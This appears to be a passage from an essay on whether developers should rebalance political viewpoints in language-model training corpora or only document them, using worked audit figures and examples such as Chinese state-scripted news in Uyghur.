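There is a strong case against rebalancing a corpus. Balancing needs a target, and people disagree about the target for the same reasons that they disagree about politics. A developer could aim for equal numbers of documents on each side, for numbers in proportion to public opinion, or, on factual questions, for numbers in proportion to the evidence. The prompt in the audit defines left and right by the positions of America's two main parties, so a corpus balanced by those labels could still look lopsided to a reader in Sweden or India.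 The measurements are also too rough to act on. In the worked example, a developer who trusted the raw ratio would have removed half the left-leaning documents. The corrected ratio implied removing about 39%, with an interval from about 20% to 53%.

Documentation also reveals choices developers have already made. The first version of the audit notes that policymakers could require developers to describe their sources and explain how they filtered them. A useful record of viewpoint fairness would give the definition, the judge and, for each side of a question, the corrected share of one-sided documents before and after every filter. Such a record would show changes like the one in Dolmino's conservative sources.

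The reply is that documenting a corpus doesn't change the model trained on it. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a tax proposal won't read a table about its training data. Developers also already filter for quality, language and duplicates, and each of those steps can shift the balance unintentionally, so leaving the corpus alone isn't neutral. Governments and campaigners who publish large amounts of free text influence the corpus too, and careful documentation would record that influence without reducing it.

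The reply is convincing where the imbalance is large, well measured and known to affect a model's answers. Chinese state-scripted news comes close to meeting all three conditions. For most questions, none of them holds yet, and developers do better to publish corrected estimates and leave the documents in place. If they intervene, adding text from the underrepresented side or giving it more weight is easier to undo than deletion. In Uyghur, for instance, a developer could look for independent writing and train on it more often, while keeping the state outlets' articles for their vocabulary and local knowledge.
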